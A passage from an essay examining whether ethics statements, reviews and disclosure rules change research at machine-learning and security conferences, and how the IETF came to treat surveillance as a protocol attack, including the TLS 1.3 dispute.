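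Authors also write about whatever the conference asks them to cover. NIME, a conference on new musical instruments, requires an ethics statement, and 49 of its 50 papers on AI in 2024 and 2025 had one. But its guidelines list funding, conflicts of interest and informed consent, and most authors wrote a paragraph on exactly those matters. A compulsory statement can therefore omit downstream harm.

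An author's employer may also matter. Barnett and colleagues looked at 25 prominent papers on generating music, 20 of which had at least one author from industry. Thirteen of the 25 included some kind of ethics statement, but only two mentioned that the system might infringe copyright, compared with 13 of the 29 useful statements at ISMIR. One team that had collected about 50,000 songs from Spotify used its statement to argue that this was legal. Barnett and colleagues suspect that companies are wary of admitting the problem, which fits these numbers, but they cannot prove it from the papers alone.

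### Harm named, but seldom reduced

Authors who discussed harm in 2021 rarely offered to address it. Liu and colleagues closely read 231 of the statements. Of these, 26 included a proposed remedy and five included one that the authors had carried out. One team, for instance, was concerned about the energy needed to train large models and supplied an approximation that reduced the computation.

More often, authors distanced their own work from harm. In 33 statements they described what a malicious user might do, and in 18 they wrote that theoretical work has no societal impact. Some argued that their paper only shared the problems of its subfield. One team working on clustering, which sorts data into groups, acknowledged that such methods raise fairness and privacy issues but expected no new harm from its own paper. Others left the matter to practitioners and told them to take care.

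Liu and colleagues worry that authors who write that no one can control the consequences of their work may believe it more firmly afterwards. They could not test this, but the possibility is a reason not to assume that every impact statement does some good.

At ICML, authors can avoid writing their own impact statement by pasting in the conference's ready-made text. Nobody seems to have published a count of how many do, although searching the published papers for the fixed wording would find them. *Tool-Genesis* (2026), a preprint on AI agents that build their own software tools, carelessly reproduces ICML's instructions to authors as its impact statement, with the ready-made text still in quotation marks.

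NeurIPS authors can also be brief. *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (2026), a statistics paper, answers "No" to the checklist question about impacts and explains that it discusses only a benefit. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) answers "Yes", calls its own impacts negligible, and refers to an appendix for the dangers of the wider field. Two papers can't show how common either answer is. Still, a reader learns more from the "No" than from ICML's text, which is the same however much thought the authors gave to impacts.

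### Did writing make authors think?

Impact statements are poor evidence of reflection, because their length may not match how much thought went into them. Abuhamad and Rheault (2020) asked researchers directly, in an online survey for *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*. Fifty people responded, about three quarters of whom had submitted a paper to NeurIPS that year.

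The vast majority of authors spent less than two hours on the impact statement, and just under half spent less than one. About 84 percent wrote it with their co-authors and no outside help. More than three quarters believed the statement played no part in the decision on their paper, and almost 90 percent found it unclear how reviewers would judge it, so an hour or two was a reasonable amount of effort.

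Some respondents were scornful. "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels," one wrote. Another called the statement a further burden on overworked researchers. Others valued the thinking more than the written statement, and one supporter wrote that the requirement "forces researchers to reflect on the impact of their research". Fifty-six percent thought "broader impact" was not the right way to frame the requirement, and 44 percent thought it was.

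The survey shows that the requirement made some researchers reflect, but it cannot show how many, because Abuhamad and Rheault recruited volunteers through mailing lists, Slack channels and social media, and people with strong feelings are more likely to answer such a survey. They also did not ask what respondents worked on next. Reflection in the last hours before a deadline comes too late to change the paper being submitted, so it would mainly benefit later projects. Nobody has followed individual authors long enough to see whether it does.

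### What ethics reviewers ask for

Ethics reviewers might do better than a form, since they respond to a particular paper and the authors know that somebody has read it. Liu and colleagues examined all 96 public ethics reviews from NeurIPS 2021, which covered 50 papers. In 64 of the reviews, reviewers asked authors to add material, and in only six did they ask them to remove something. One of the six reviewers suggested dropping experiments that predicted whether a person was attractive. Reviewers asked authors to identify or discuss a problem in about half of the reviews, and to reduce one in about a quarter.

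Authors replied to 56 of the reviews and agreed to at least some of the suggestions each time. In one small case of redirection, a reviewer's question led a group to promise to replace a collection of images that its creators had withdrawn. The group explained that it had used the collection "simply because" an earlier paper had.

However, these exchanges give too favourable an impression. NeurIPS had accepted most of the papers, and reviews of 215 rejected papers were never made public. Moreover, the chairs checked whether authors had kept their promises only for papers accepted on conditions. Finding out whether other authors made the changes they promised requires comparing successive versions of their papers.

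### Following flagged papers to their next version

Nishi and colleagues made that comparison for ICLR, the one large machine-learning conference that publishes all its submissions and reviews, including those of rejected papers. They gathered 47,893 submissions and 185,194 reviews from 2021 to 2026 and looked for reviews in which the reviewer had ticked the box requesting an ethics review. The public data for 2021 contain no flags. They found 2,498 flagged papers in the later years, and the yearly number rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026.

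Of these papers, 1,857 had been rejected by ICLR or withdrawn by their authors. Nishi and colleagues wanted to know what became of this group, because the original reviewers no longer had any influence over it. Authors often rename a rejected paper, rewrite the abstract or change the list of co-authors, so the team searched OpenAlex, an open index of scholarly work, using variants of the title, the authors' surnames and key terms from the abstract. They ranked the 6,618 results by similarity and date, kept the 601 best matches, and read each pair of papers. They confirmed that 446 were later versions of the same project.

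For each pair, they found the reviewer's concern, compared the relevant parts of both versions and assigned the case to one of five categories. The table shows the results and gives an invented example for each category, using the program that tracks pedestrians between street cameras. In each example, a reviewer has flagged the program because the people in the footage never agreed to take part.

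| Change after the flag | What the tracker's authors might do | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No observable change | submit the same paper elsewhere | 217 | 48.7% |
| Mainly rhetorical | add a paragraph on privacy | 153 | 34.3% |
| Procedures and methods | film consenting volunteers and retrain the program | 57 | 12.8% |
| Primarily procedures | restrict who can download the footage | 14 | 3.1% |
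| Primarily methods | blur every face and run the tests again | 5 | 1.1% |

In the 370 papers in the first two rows (83 percent), the authors either did not address the concern or changed only how they wrote about it. In the other 76, they had taken steps such as removing identifying details, obtaining consent, adding safety tests or limiting access to data.

To learn why, Nishi and colleagues read the complete review histories of 25 papers. While reviewers could still raise their scores, authors often answered the ethical criticism at length and made partial concessions that did not appear in the next version. Usually only one of the three to five reviewers had raised the ethical concern, and the others wrote about technical matters. In at least one case, the reviewer who stressed ethics gave the paper a 6, while the reviewers who did not flag ethical concerns gave it a 4 or a 5. Authors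 who wanted their paper accepted next time had good reason to address the technical complaints first.

The researchers also invited authors from all 25 papers to an interview, and three agreed. One described revisions that were "mostly metric based", such as adding another table, and saw peer review as a way to filter out papers. Another had rewritten the introduction and abstract but left the methods and results essentially unchanged, and compared review to a coin flip.

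The remaining interview fits the thesis less well. This author considered several of the concerns "fair points" but saw the main criticism as a matter of presentation, and called peer review an editorial process. The team cut the disputed part of the paper, but it also recruited 5,000 people for another round of annotation, a substantial piece of new research. Authors evidently do sometimes carry out expensive new work after a rejection, though the interview does not show that the ethics flag prompted it.

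### How much weight the 83 percent can bear

The result covers only projects that reappeared in public. Nishi and colleagues did not confirm a later version of the other 1,411 rejected or withdrawn papers. Some authors will have given up for ordinary reasons, and others were probably still revising, particularly those whose papers were flagged in 2026, who had only months to publish a revision. But some may have abandoned a project because a reviewer persuaded them it was harmful. This method cannot detect that kind of redirection, which would be the strongest.

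If none of the missing authors changed course because of the flag, authors made relevant changes in only 76 of the 1,857 projects, or 4 percent. If all of them did, the figure would be 80 percent. The higher figure is hardly credible, because conferences reject most papers on technical grounds and authors abandon many of those. Even so, the 17 percent figure cannot represent all flagged projects.

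The matching probably also favoured unchanged papers. Nishi and colleagues ranked candidates partly by how closely their titles and abstracts resembled the originals. A team that rebuilt its project in response to a flag would probably change both, which would make its paper harder to find than one resubmitted unchanged.

They also left out the 641 flagged ICLR papers that were neither rejected nor withdrawn. Their authors had to satisfy reviewers who could still influence the decision, so they may have made more changes.

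Some flags are mistaken, as the NeurIPS ethics reviews of 2021 showed, and a mistaken flag should not change the research. In six of the 25 ICLR histories, the practice at issue had been in place before the review. The five categories record what authors did but not whether the reviewer was right. If the tracker team had obtained consent all along and merely forgotten to mention it, adding one sentence would fully answer the flag but would still count as a rhetorical change.

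The true effect would be smaller than 17 percent if some authors added safety tests because the field had begun to expect them, or because a co-author had planned them from the start. The study has no comparison group of similar rejected papers that nobody had flagged, so it can't separate these changes from the effect of a flag. A commenter on Hullman's post proposed a cleaner experiment for impact statements, in which NeurIPS would exempt a random half of its papers and compare the two groups' effects on society a year later. No conference appears to have tried it. Measuring those effects would be hard, but comparing the authors' next papers would be feasible.

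The 153 rhetorical changes also have some value. Nishi and colleagues accept that authors can improve a paper by narrowing its claims, explaining its limitations or documenting where its data came from. Adding a warning that the tracker fails on people in similar coats would not change the program, but it would give a police force that reads the paper a reason not to arrest somebody on a match alone. Such disclosure protects people only if someone using the work reads the warning and acts on it.

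Even with these reservations, the study suggests that a flag by itself does not usually redirect research. Almost half of the confirmed resubmissions showed no response to the concern, not even an extra sentence, which would have taken little effort to add. The three interviews are too few to explain this, but the review histories support the explanation that authors make concessions to people who can reject their paper, and different reviewers at the next conference may never raise the concern. Nishi and colleagues therefore propose that authors disclose earlier flags when they resubmit.

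Program chairs have more influence when they accept a paper conditionally, as the NeurIPS chairs did in 2020 and 2021. Authors will remove a dataset if publication depends on it, even though that can mean rerunning their experiments. But the chairs set conditions on only 15 of the more than 18,000 submissions in those two years, and some of those authors only had to rewrite a paragraph.

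## How did computer-security conferences come to require ethics analysis?

The most convincing way for security researchers to test an attack is often on a system that other people are using, so their experiments can harm strangers before anyone has written a paper. Two experiments of this kind pushed the field's conferences to take ethics more seriously. The USENIX Security Symposium, one of the largest of these conferences, required every author to discuss ethics for its 2025 meeting, but has already withdrawn that requirement for 2027.

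### Two experiments on people who had not agreed

In 2015 Sam Burnett and Nick Feamster published Encore, a system for measuring web censorship around the world through ordinary people's browsers. When somebody visited a participating website, code on the page made the browser request material from another site that the visitor's government might block, then reported whether the request had succeeded. Visitors did not know about these requests, which could look to a repressive government like attempts to open banned pages. SIGCOMM, a networking conference, published the paper with a statement about its ethics on the first page.

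The second experiment is known as "Hypocrite Commits". To test whether an attacker could slip vulnerabilities into open-source software, researchers at the University of Minnesota sent deliberately flawed changes to the maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, without asking them first. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P) accepted their paper for 2021, but they withdrew it after an outcry.

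*Ethics in Computer Security Research* (Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Minnesota team had not realized it was enrolling the maintainers in a study. Peer reviewers advised the team to consult its university's review board, which decided that the research did not involve human subjects. USENIX now warns authors that a board's approval is not enough, because such boards are not expected to understand security research well.

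The scandals only partly explain the ethics requirements. In *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2026) traced the rules at the four leading security conferences through 99 calls for papers, 12 messages from program chairs and 37 review forms. They also counted ethics-related terms in papers published from 2000 to 2024 and interviewed ten senior and ten junior researchers. Nine of the 20 researchers mentioned Hypocrite Commits as a reason for the growing attention to ethics, but one senior researcher called it only "a catalyst". USENIX Security first mentioned ethics in its call for papers for 2013, two years before Encore appeared.

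### Why did conferences ignore the Menlo Report?

The field already had a set of principles that covered both experiments. Around 2009, researchers were arguing about botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers, and whether it was acceptable to infiltrate one in order to study it. Workshops on the subject led to the Menlo Report of 2012, which adapted the Belmont Report, a guide to medical research from the 1970s, to information technology. It has four principles:

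- *Respect for persons*: obtain informed consent and protect vulnerable people.
- *Beneficence*: weigh harms against benefits, and keep people's information confidential.
- *Justice*: share the burdens and benefits of research fairly.
- *Respect for law and public interest*: comply with the law and be open about the work.

The most important change was to widen the group of people researchers should consider. *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems* (Kohno, Acar and Loh, 2023) explains that the report asks researchers to consider everyone their work on data and live systems may affect, as well as the people who consented to take part. That group includes the visitors in Encore and the Linux maintainers.

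Yet none of the four conferences mentioned the report in a call for papers until 2022, when IEEE S&P did. Hantke and colleagues conclude that the debates behind it had reached only a small circle of researchers interested in ethics. Some of their interviewees also found the report too tied to the problems of its time and not very "actionable". *Knowledge-Base Practicality for Cybersecurity Research Ethics Evaluation* (2020) similarly criticizes the report and its companion volume for providing a method without recommending concrete practices for specific activities.

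The conferences also needed a written standard less when they were small. Program committees used to meet in one room and discuss every submission, and interviewees recalled that ethics was "an implicit question for the reviewers". Submissions have more than doubled since 2020, and the larger committees cannot rely on someone in the room to raise ethical concerns.

### From one sentence to a mandatory section

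USENIX Security's first ethics rule, in 2013, was a single sentence in the call for papers. The Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS) introduced a rule in 2015, as did IEEE S&P and the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (CCS) in 2017.

In 2022 IEEE S&P and USENIX Security set up research ethics committees. USENIX's first committee had 15 experienced program committee members. NDSS now has a committee too, while at CCS the chairs of the subject tracks handle ethics review. The committees examine flagged papers and advise the program chairs, who decide. Ethics review at NeurIPS works in much the same way.

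A committee that reads only the papers reviewers flag will miss any problems the reviewers overlook. Authors can overlook them too. One interviewee told Hantke and colleagues that the papers with the most ethical problems are those whose authors "don't realize that ethics is applicable", and *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) also suggests lack of awareness as a cause. For 2025, USENIX therefore required all authors to discuss ethics, even if they thought the subject did not apply to them. The table shows how the rule has changed since then.

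| USENIX Security | Must authors discuss ethics? | Form | If they leave it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | recommended when relevant | free | no automatic penalty |
| 2025 | yes | a section, with an extra page shared with open science | the chairs may reject the paper |
| 2026 | yes, normally by analysing stakeholders | a separate appendix of up to one page | the chairs may reject the paper without review |
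| 2027 | "strongly encouraged" | a labelled section in the appendix | reviewers may ask for more information |

The 2025 rule caught many authors unprepared. Hantke and colleagues, citing a message from the program chairs, write that over 20 percent of papers in that year's first submission cycle were rejected, primarily for missing ethics sections. The chairs administratively rejected 350 of the year's 2,385 submissions, 245 of them in the first cycle, according to their figures quoted in *An Analysis of the Peer Review Process in Security* (Doupé, 2025). If about half of the year's papers arrived in that cycle, 245 is slightly more than 20 percent.

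The chairs attributed the 350 rejections to breaches of the submission policies, which cover anonymity, page limits and formatting as well as ethics, and gave no separate figure for ethics. The claim that missing ethics sections were the main cause therefore rests on Hantke and colleagues' account.

Their account is plausible. Shortly before the first deadline, USENIX's *Announcement and Call for Papers* (2024) listed among its changes an "extra page to discuss ethics considerations", which an author could easily have read as optional. USENIX then specified a separate ethics section placed just before the references, and administrative rejections fell to 105 in the second cycle. Either way, the chairs were enforcing a rule about paperwork, so these rejections are not evidence of whether the research was ethical.

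### What a stakeholder analysis contains

For 2026, USENIX also required authors to analyse the effects on stakeholders, meaning everyone the research might affect, or justify a different approach. For example, if a team had found a way to open a popular electronic door lock without the key, its stakeholder analysis would have four parts.

1. **Stakeholders.** The team lists the people and organizations involved, such as the owners of the locks, the manufacturer, society at large and the researchers themselves. For each, it describes the effects of the experiments and the effects of publishing them.
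2. **Impacts.** The team states which ethical principles it considered, with the Menlo Report as a starting point. It looks for tangible harms, such as burglary, and for violations of rights that cause no tangible harm, such as reading a lock's record of when a stranger comes home.
3. **Mitigations.** The team explains how it reduced the harms, perhaps by testing only locks it had bought. It must also admit what remains, for example that older locks cannot receive an update.
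4. **Decision.** The team explains why it went ahead with the research and, separately, why it chose to publish. If weighing harms against benefits favours one answer and respect for individual rights favours another, it explains which it followed.

USENIX told authors not to pick a conclusion and then look for an argument to support it, and not to assume a procedure is acceptable because earlier researchers used it. It also reminded them that the most ethical choice is sometimes to abandon the research or leave it unpublished. These instructions are much more demanding than the NeurIPS checklist, because authors have to defend the decision to do the work at all. USENIX also required the published paper to include the analysis, so readers can judge it.

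The last step has a weakness, because everyone who submits a paper has already decided to do the research and publish it. Reviewers therefore see only analyses that conclude in favor of doing both. USENIX advised authors to start thinking about ethics as early as possible, but a conference cannot check when they started.

### The 2027 reversal

The first change listed in USENIX's July 2026 *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026) is that the ethics appendix is "no longer mandatory (but is strongly encouraged)". The organizers expect papers using established approaches to need only "limited ethical analysis", and want authors and reviewers to focus on work with new or substantial risks. Reviewers must still evaluate "the ethics of both the research and the implications of all submissions", and the chairs and program committee can still reject a paper on ethical grounds. The open-science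 appendix, in which authors say where to find their code and data, remains mandatory.

Under the new rule, a cryptographer with a routine proof no longer has to write a page on ethics when there is little to discuss. But authors now decide whether their own paper needs an ethics discussion, and the 2025 rule existed because authors often fail to notice serious problems in their work. Reviewers will have to find those problems with less help. A month after the announcement, Hantke and colleagues published the opposite recommendation, that ethics sections should be mandatory with clearly defined exceptions. They proposed that authors seeking an exemption first answer a short list of questions about stakeholders, impacts, mitigations and the decision to proceed.

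### Reflection or mere compliance?

The interviews support both sides of this dispute. More than half of the researchers who spoke to Hantke and colleagues said that ethics sections helped them reflect on their work. One said of USENIX Security 2025, "I thought more about ethics than I did for any other conference." But a program chair said that "almost anyone I've talked to hates it", mainly because of the rejections without review.

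Several participants warned that heavy rules encourage mere compliance. One senior researcher compared them to strict password policies, which led people to reuse passwords and choose weaker ones. Two junior researchers said they had copied phrases from other papers or had a language model write the ethics section. Half of the interviewees complained that conferences change their guidelines every year, and one had seen one of the four conferences reject a paper on ethical grounds and another accept it.

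Twenty interviews cannot show how common these practices are. People who agree to talk about research ethics probably care more about it than their colleagues do, so if some of them copied their ethics sections, the habit may well be more common in the field as a whole. The study is also not entirely independent of the rules it assesses, since one co-author, Ben Stock, was a program co-chair of USENIX Security 2026. The lead author, a doctoral researcher, conducted the interviews.

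The keyword counts cover the years before the mandate. Ethics-related terms were largely absent from papers well into the late 2000s, but by 2024 they appeared in 22.3 percent of papers at the four conferences, ranging from 16.5 percent at CCS to 28.3 percent at USENIX Security. Hantke and colleagues found no clear change after the Menlo Report or after each conference's first mention of ethics, which suggests that mentioning ethics in a call for papers has little effect by itself. They caution that part of the rise may reflect more research on human users, where authors have long discussed ethics.

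A study by Sri Ramulu and colleagues supports that caution. They checked all 1,154 papers from the four conferences in 2024 by hand and found no discussion of ethics in 839, or 73 percent. Of the 116 papers that involved human subjects, 102 discussed ethics, compared with 213 of the other 1,038, or about 21 percent. Many of the papers that did not discuss ethics were proofs or system designs, whose authors may have had little to report about their own conduct.

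When authors discussed ethics, they most often wrote about balancing or reducing risks (159 papers), confidentiality (110) and informed consent (89). Only 18 papers dealt with fairness and 11 with protecting vulnerable people. The reasoning in 251 papers fitted the principles of the Menlo Report, but only 36 papers named it. A few authors said they had followed ethical guidelines without naming them. The team also interviewed 24 researchers, who strongly wanted research to be ethical but were inconsistent in the values they considered and the decisions they reached. The counts are approximate because, after the first 460 papers, only one person coded each paper, with spot checks by the lead author.

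### Where the two kinds of harm meet

Encore and Hypocrite Commits both raised concerns about harm caused by the research process, and most of what authors write about still concerns this kind of harm. Consent and confidentiality, for example, protect the people in a study. Many of the terms that Hantke and colleagues counted also concern the research process, since they refer to review boards and their approval.

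The written rules go further. Since 2025 USENIX has asked authors to address harm from publishing their work as well as from carrying it out, including harm "in the future". USENIX gives the example of a program that finds software flaws faster, which attackers could use as easily as defenders. But it asks researchers who build such a program only to "think broadly" about good and bad effects, including when they choose a project. NeurIPS asks for roughly as much about most downstream harm.

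Security conferences are much stricter about one downstream harm, an attack that uses a vulnerability the researchers found. If the team with the door lock publishes its method before anyone has fixed the lock, burglars can use it. The burglars would do the harm, but the researchers decide who hears about the flaw first. Keeping the flaw secret is also dangerous, because a criminal may discover it independently. USENIX therefore expects researchers to inform the manufacturer, or an organization that coordinates such warnings, as soon as they find a vulnerability, unless they have convincing reasons why waiting is better for the public. The program committee may reject a paper if the researchers have neither informed anyone nor given such reasons.

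Reviewers can check this rule as easily as a rule about data collection, by asking whom the authors told, when, and what happened next. Authors who forgot to send a warning can often still do so while the paper is under review, whereas nobody can undo the mistreatment of a participant. The rule also follows a practice that researchers already accept. In 2024, before any of the four conferences required an ethics section, Sri Ramulu and colleagues found that 257 papers mentioned disclosing vulnerabilities. Smaller conferences have borrowed the standard. For example, Financial Cryptography and Data Security adapted the guidelines on its 2025 *Ethics and Etiquette* page from IEEE S&P.

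Disclosure still takes some judgment. Researchers told Hantke and colleagues about vendors that had broken agreements on when to make a flaw public, and about hardware makers whose products take years to change. More importantly, the rule works because the maker of a flawed product can usually repair it. Researchers who write a program that finds flaws faster have no manufacturer to warn about the program itself, and no change would make it useful only to defenders.

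## How did surveillance become a technical matter for internet engineers?

Internet protocols are the rules by which computers exchange data. If a protocol lets strangers read people's messages, the engineers who write protocols can change it. Between 1993 and 2014, the IETF gradually came to treat surveillance as a fault that could be fixed by changing protocols, although it avoided taking a view on whether surveillance is wrong.

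### How the IETF decides

Anyone can join the mailing list of an IETF working group, criticize its drafts and propose others. The group revises a draft until it reaches rough consensus, meaning broad but not necessarily unanimous agreement. The IETF's steering group, the IESG, then issues a *Last Call* for final comments from everyone and decides whether to approve the document. A separate committee, the Internet Architecture Board (IAB), oversees the internet's overall design.

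This procedure favours arguments about engineering. Participants come from competing companies and countries with different laws, so they are unlikely to agree on how much power the police should have. They may still agree that a design has a security flaw that criminals will find. Someone who wants a working group to deal with a social harm therefore has the best chance if they describe it as a defect in the protocol.

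### A compulsory section on security

The IETF publishes its standards as RFCs, a numbered series that also includes non-binding advisory and research texts. *Instructions to RFC Authors* (Postel, 1993) required every RFC to discuss security in a section near the end. The rule was a single sentence, and many authors evidently did the minimum. Ten years later, *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations* (Rescorla and Korver, 2003) called these sections "relatively weak". Readers later made similar complaints about impact statements at NeurIPS.

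Rescorla and Korver told authors to list the attacks that a protocol resists, those it does not, and those they consider out of scope "(and why!)". Authors must consider eavesdropping, and should discuss what could go wrong if people misapply the protocol. The steering group can enforce this because it has the expertise to judge the section and the power to hold up the document. According to the guidelines, it generally will not approve a standard without strong authentication, which lets computers verify who they are communicating with.

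The guidelines assume an attacker who controls the network between two computers but neither computer. An eavesdropper on a cable is therefore in scope, but a website that sells its visitors' data mostly is not, because the protocol delivered the data to the right place. Protocols also cannot detect some kinds of misuse. An email system cannot easily distinguish spam from other mail because, as Rescorla and Korver write, the difference is "almost entirely social".

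### The case against weak encryption

In the 1990s the US government treated encryption software as a weapon and required a licence to export it. To sell its browser abroad, Netscape gave foreign users a version with short, weak keys. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin recounts the IETF's reaction in *Reflections on Ten Years Past the Snowden Revelations* (Farrell, Badii et al., 2023). At a 1995 meeting in Danvers, Massachusetts, participants agreed overwhelmingly that IETF standards should use the best security available, regardless of national policies.

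The IAB and IESG (1996) went further in RFC 1984, a public statement against export controls, limits on key length and bans on encryption. They also opposed *key escrow*, in which a government or another third party holds copies of users' keys. They argued that if one country can break a system, others can too. They added that an escrow centre gives attackers a new target, and that serious criminals would encrypt their messages by another method first. If a government held the keys people use for digital signatures, a defendant could also claim that the government had forged the evidence.

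They also argued that export controls would put a country's companies at a disadvantage. The statement was openly about public policy, but its technical warnings have held up well. A compromise that let export versions of browsers use strong encryption only with financial institutions left weaknesses that researchers discovered about 20 years later.

In the IAB's *1998 Statements on Cryptography*, the IAB and the IESG cited RFC 1984 to oppose new international export controls. In 2015 the IESG raised RFC 1984 to Best Current Practice, a category for the IETF's agreed recommendations, without changing the text. The IESG's *Document Action* gives "symbolic reasons" among others, and mentions that the number was worth keeping. *1984* is also the title of George Orwell's novel about a surveillance state.

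### Refusing to standardize wiretaps

Telephone companies had long helped the police tap calls, often because the law required it, and some telephone standards included wiretapping functions. In 1999, members of an IETF working group on internet telephony asked whether they should add such functions too. The steering group created a public mailing list called Raven to discuss the question. In the opening message, the IETF asked whether refusing would leave the work to other standards bodies, and whether it could make wiretapping more secure by doing the work itself.

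Close to 500 people subscribed to a mailing list about whether IETF standards should include wiretapping functions. At a meeting in Washington, 29 people spoke before a show of hands. Few strongly supported the functions and many opposed them, but a sizeable part of the audience abstained. The IETF (2000) then announced in RFC 2804 that it would not consider requirements for wiretapping when it wrote standards.

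It gave two main reasons. Wiretapping laws differ between countries, so an international body was the wrong place to design for them. A hidden means of access would also weaken security even when nobody was using it, because it would make protocols more complex and someone would have to guard it.

The IETF took no position on whether wiretapping is immoral, because its participants disagreed and nobody can detect the morality of an act "on the wire". But it argued that wiretapping tools would probably serve illegal ends as well as legal ones, since experience showed that people use effective tools for purposes their designers never intended. Many machine-learning authors say they cannot make this kind of argument about foreseeable downstream harm.

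Even someone who believes that every lawful wiretap is justified can agree with the security argument. But the argument only shows that wiretapping support has a drawback, which a government might accept in order to catch criminals. The IETF accepts complexity for other features that it considers useful. By refusing to do so for wiretapping, the IETF put confidential communication ahead of police access, which is a political choice even if most people made it for engineering reasons.

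When the IETF declined to standardize wiretapping, it pointed out that police could still tap unencrypted traffic with ordinary network features, and it encouraged companies to publish their wiretapping designs so that others could find flaws. Cisco, which makes network equipment, published its design as an RFC in 2004. The IETF's steering group added a note referring readers to RFC 2804 for the IETF's reasons for not standardizing such designs.

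### From privacy advice to a declared attack

In July 2013 the IAB issued RFC 6973, *Privacy Considerations for Internet Protocols* (Cooper, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2013), modelled on the security guidelines. It did not require every document to have a privacy section. It advised designers to consider the uses they expect and can foresee, "but not to imagine every possible deployment scenario". Someone who extends HTTP, the web's basic protocol, need not analyse every website that will use the extension, from personal pages to sites that hold health records.

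A month earlier, The Guardian had begun to report on documents that Edward Snowden had taken from the US National Security Agency (NSA). The documents described secret court orders and taps on communications lines. Engineers had known that such surveillance was possible, but its scale surprised them. Stephen Farrell, then a member of the steering group, recalls in the 2023 essays that very many found it "quite annoying". They discussed it at a well-attended plenary that November and at a workshop for 150 engineers in London early the next year.

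In May 2014 the IETF adopted RFC 7258 as a Best Current Practice. Farrell and Tschofenig (2014), in *Pervasive Monitoring Is an Attack*, argue in four steps:

1. An attack is behaviour that subverts the intent of the people communicating, without their agreement.
2. Pervasive monitoring, the indiscriminate collection of messages or data about them on a very large scale, does exactly that.
3. Spy agencies, companies and criminals can all use the same techniques, so a protocol cannot stop the worst of them while admitting the others.
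4. Motive is therefore irrelevant to the design, and engineers should make monitoring harder wherever they can.

"Pervasive Monitoring Is an Attack" (RFC 7258) says that better protocols can make surveillance more expensive or force those who do it into the open, but it does not promise to end surveillance. Anyone who writes an IETF specification must have a good answer, if asked, to whether pervasive monitoring is relevant and how they have considered it, though they need not add another compulsory section. That is a stronger demand than any in RFC 8280, later advice on human rights from a group in the Internet Research Task Force, the IETF's sister body for research. Stephen Farrell and Hannes Tschofenig, who wrote RFC 7258, left the legal and political responses to others.

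Participants sent more than 1,000 emails during the Last Call. Farrell writes that they broadly agreed with the message, but that a number of them considered putting it into the IETF's own documents and procedures controversial.

### How technical is the word "attack"?

In *RFC 7258 : Pervasive Monitoring Is an Attack*, the French engineer Stéphane Bortzmeyer (2014) admired the RFC but rejected its description as technical, calling it "100 % politique". He has a point, because the definition of an attack depends on whose wishes count. Farrell and Tschofenig based theirs on the wishes of the people communicating. A government could reply that its citizens have also agreed, through their legislature, to some surveillance.

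RFC 7258 and RFC 2804 share the premise that a protocol cannot distinguish good eavesdroppers from bad ones. The IETF used this premise in 2000 to explain why it took no moral position, and again in 2014 to justify defending against all eavesdroppers. The premise is sound, but it shows only that a protocol must either resist all eavesdroppers or admit them all. Choosing resistance also requires believing that the harm from criminals and hostile governments outweighs what the police would gain, which is a judgment about society as well as about protocols. Many people do believe this, and RFC 1984 gives good reasons for it.

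Even so, the technical wording let people who disagreed about the NSA agree on what a protocol should do, and it put surveillance among the attacks that designers already had to consider. RFC 2804 had not gone so far, because its definition of wiretapping covered only listeners who targeted someone. It explicitly excluded random monitoring of a large population unless somebody then filtered the results.

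### The fight over TLS 1.3

The TLS protocol encrypts traffic to web addresses beginning with "https". In older versions, a server could use one long-lived private key to set up all its sessions, and anyone with a copy of the key could decrypt them, including sessions recorded earlier. Banks and other large companies used copies of their servers' keys to inspect traffic inside their own data centres.

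Drafts of a new version, TLS 1.3, replaced that method with ephemeral Diffie–Hellman key exchange. In simplified form, the browser chooses a secret number $a$ and sends $g^a$, where $g$ is public, while the server chooses a secret $b$ and sends $g^b$. Each raises what it receives to the power of its own secret, so both obtain $g^{ab}$ and derive the encryption keys from it. An eavesdropper who sees only $g^a$ and $g^b$ cannot feasibly compute $g^{ab}$. Because both sides choose new secrets for every session, someone who breaks into the server later cannot decrypt old traffic. This property, called *forward secrecy*, also stopped the companies' monitoring tools from working.

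In September 2016 Andrew Kennedy of BITS, the technology policy division of a US financial industry association, asked the TLS group to delay its Last Call. He wanted the group to address companies' needs as effectively as it had addressed internet surveillance. Kennedy (2016) added in *Industry Concerns about TLS 1.3* that firms were legally required to keep records of employees' communications. Another participant, Ladd (2016), replied, "don't pretend your problems are our problems."

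Kennedy objected that IETF protocols also run inside companies, so the group should consider both settings. Someone else wished more network operators would join the discussion, and Rich Salz replied in *Industry Concerns about TLS 1.3* that nothing had ever stopped them. That was true, but an open mailing list does little to help people who learn of a change only when the standard is nearly finished.

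At an IETF meeting that November, Fenter and Witty asked to work with the IETF on a standard solution (*TLS Visibility Inside the Data Center*, 2016). Green, Droms and colleagues proposed one in *Data Center use of Static Diffie-Hellman in TLS 1.3* (2017). A server would reuse the same $b$ for every session, so a monitoring device with a copy of $b$ could take $g^a$ from the traffic and compute $g^{ab}$. Companies would do this only inside their networks, to trace faults, detect fraud and intruders, and satisfy auditors. Customers' browsers would still get a fresh key for each connection.

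Opponents replied that companies could monitor traffic in other ways, for instance on the servers themselves. The proposal had discussed the alternatives and described each as inadequate.

| Alternative | The operators' objection |
|---|---|
| Export the key of every session | A large company would have billions of keys to manage |
| Decrypt traffic only at the edge of the network | This misses traffic between internal servers |
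| Put decrypting proxies throughout the network | Each adds cost, delay and a risk of failure |
| Read only the unencrypted headers | They do not identify users or transactions |
| Rely on server logs | Programmers cannot anticipate every fault |
| Monitor on the servers themselves | Servers cannot do their own work and record every packet |

Green and colleagues conceded that their method was "a deliberate weakening of some security properties". Anyone who stole the key could decrypt past sessions. Tim Bray's *TLS 1 3 Wiretapping* (2017) describes the reaction as "a ferocious outburst of controversy".

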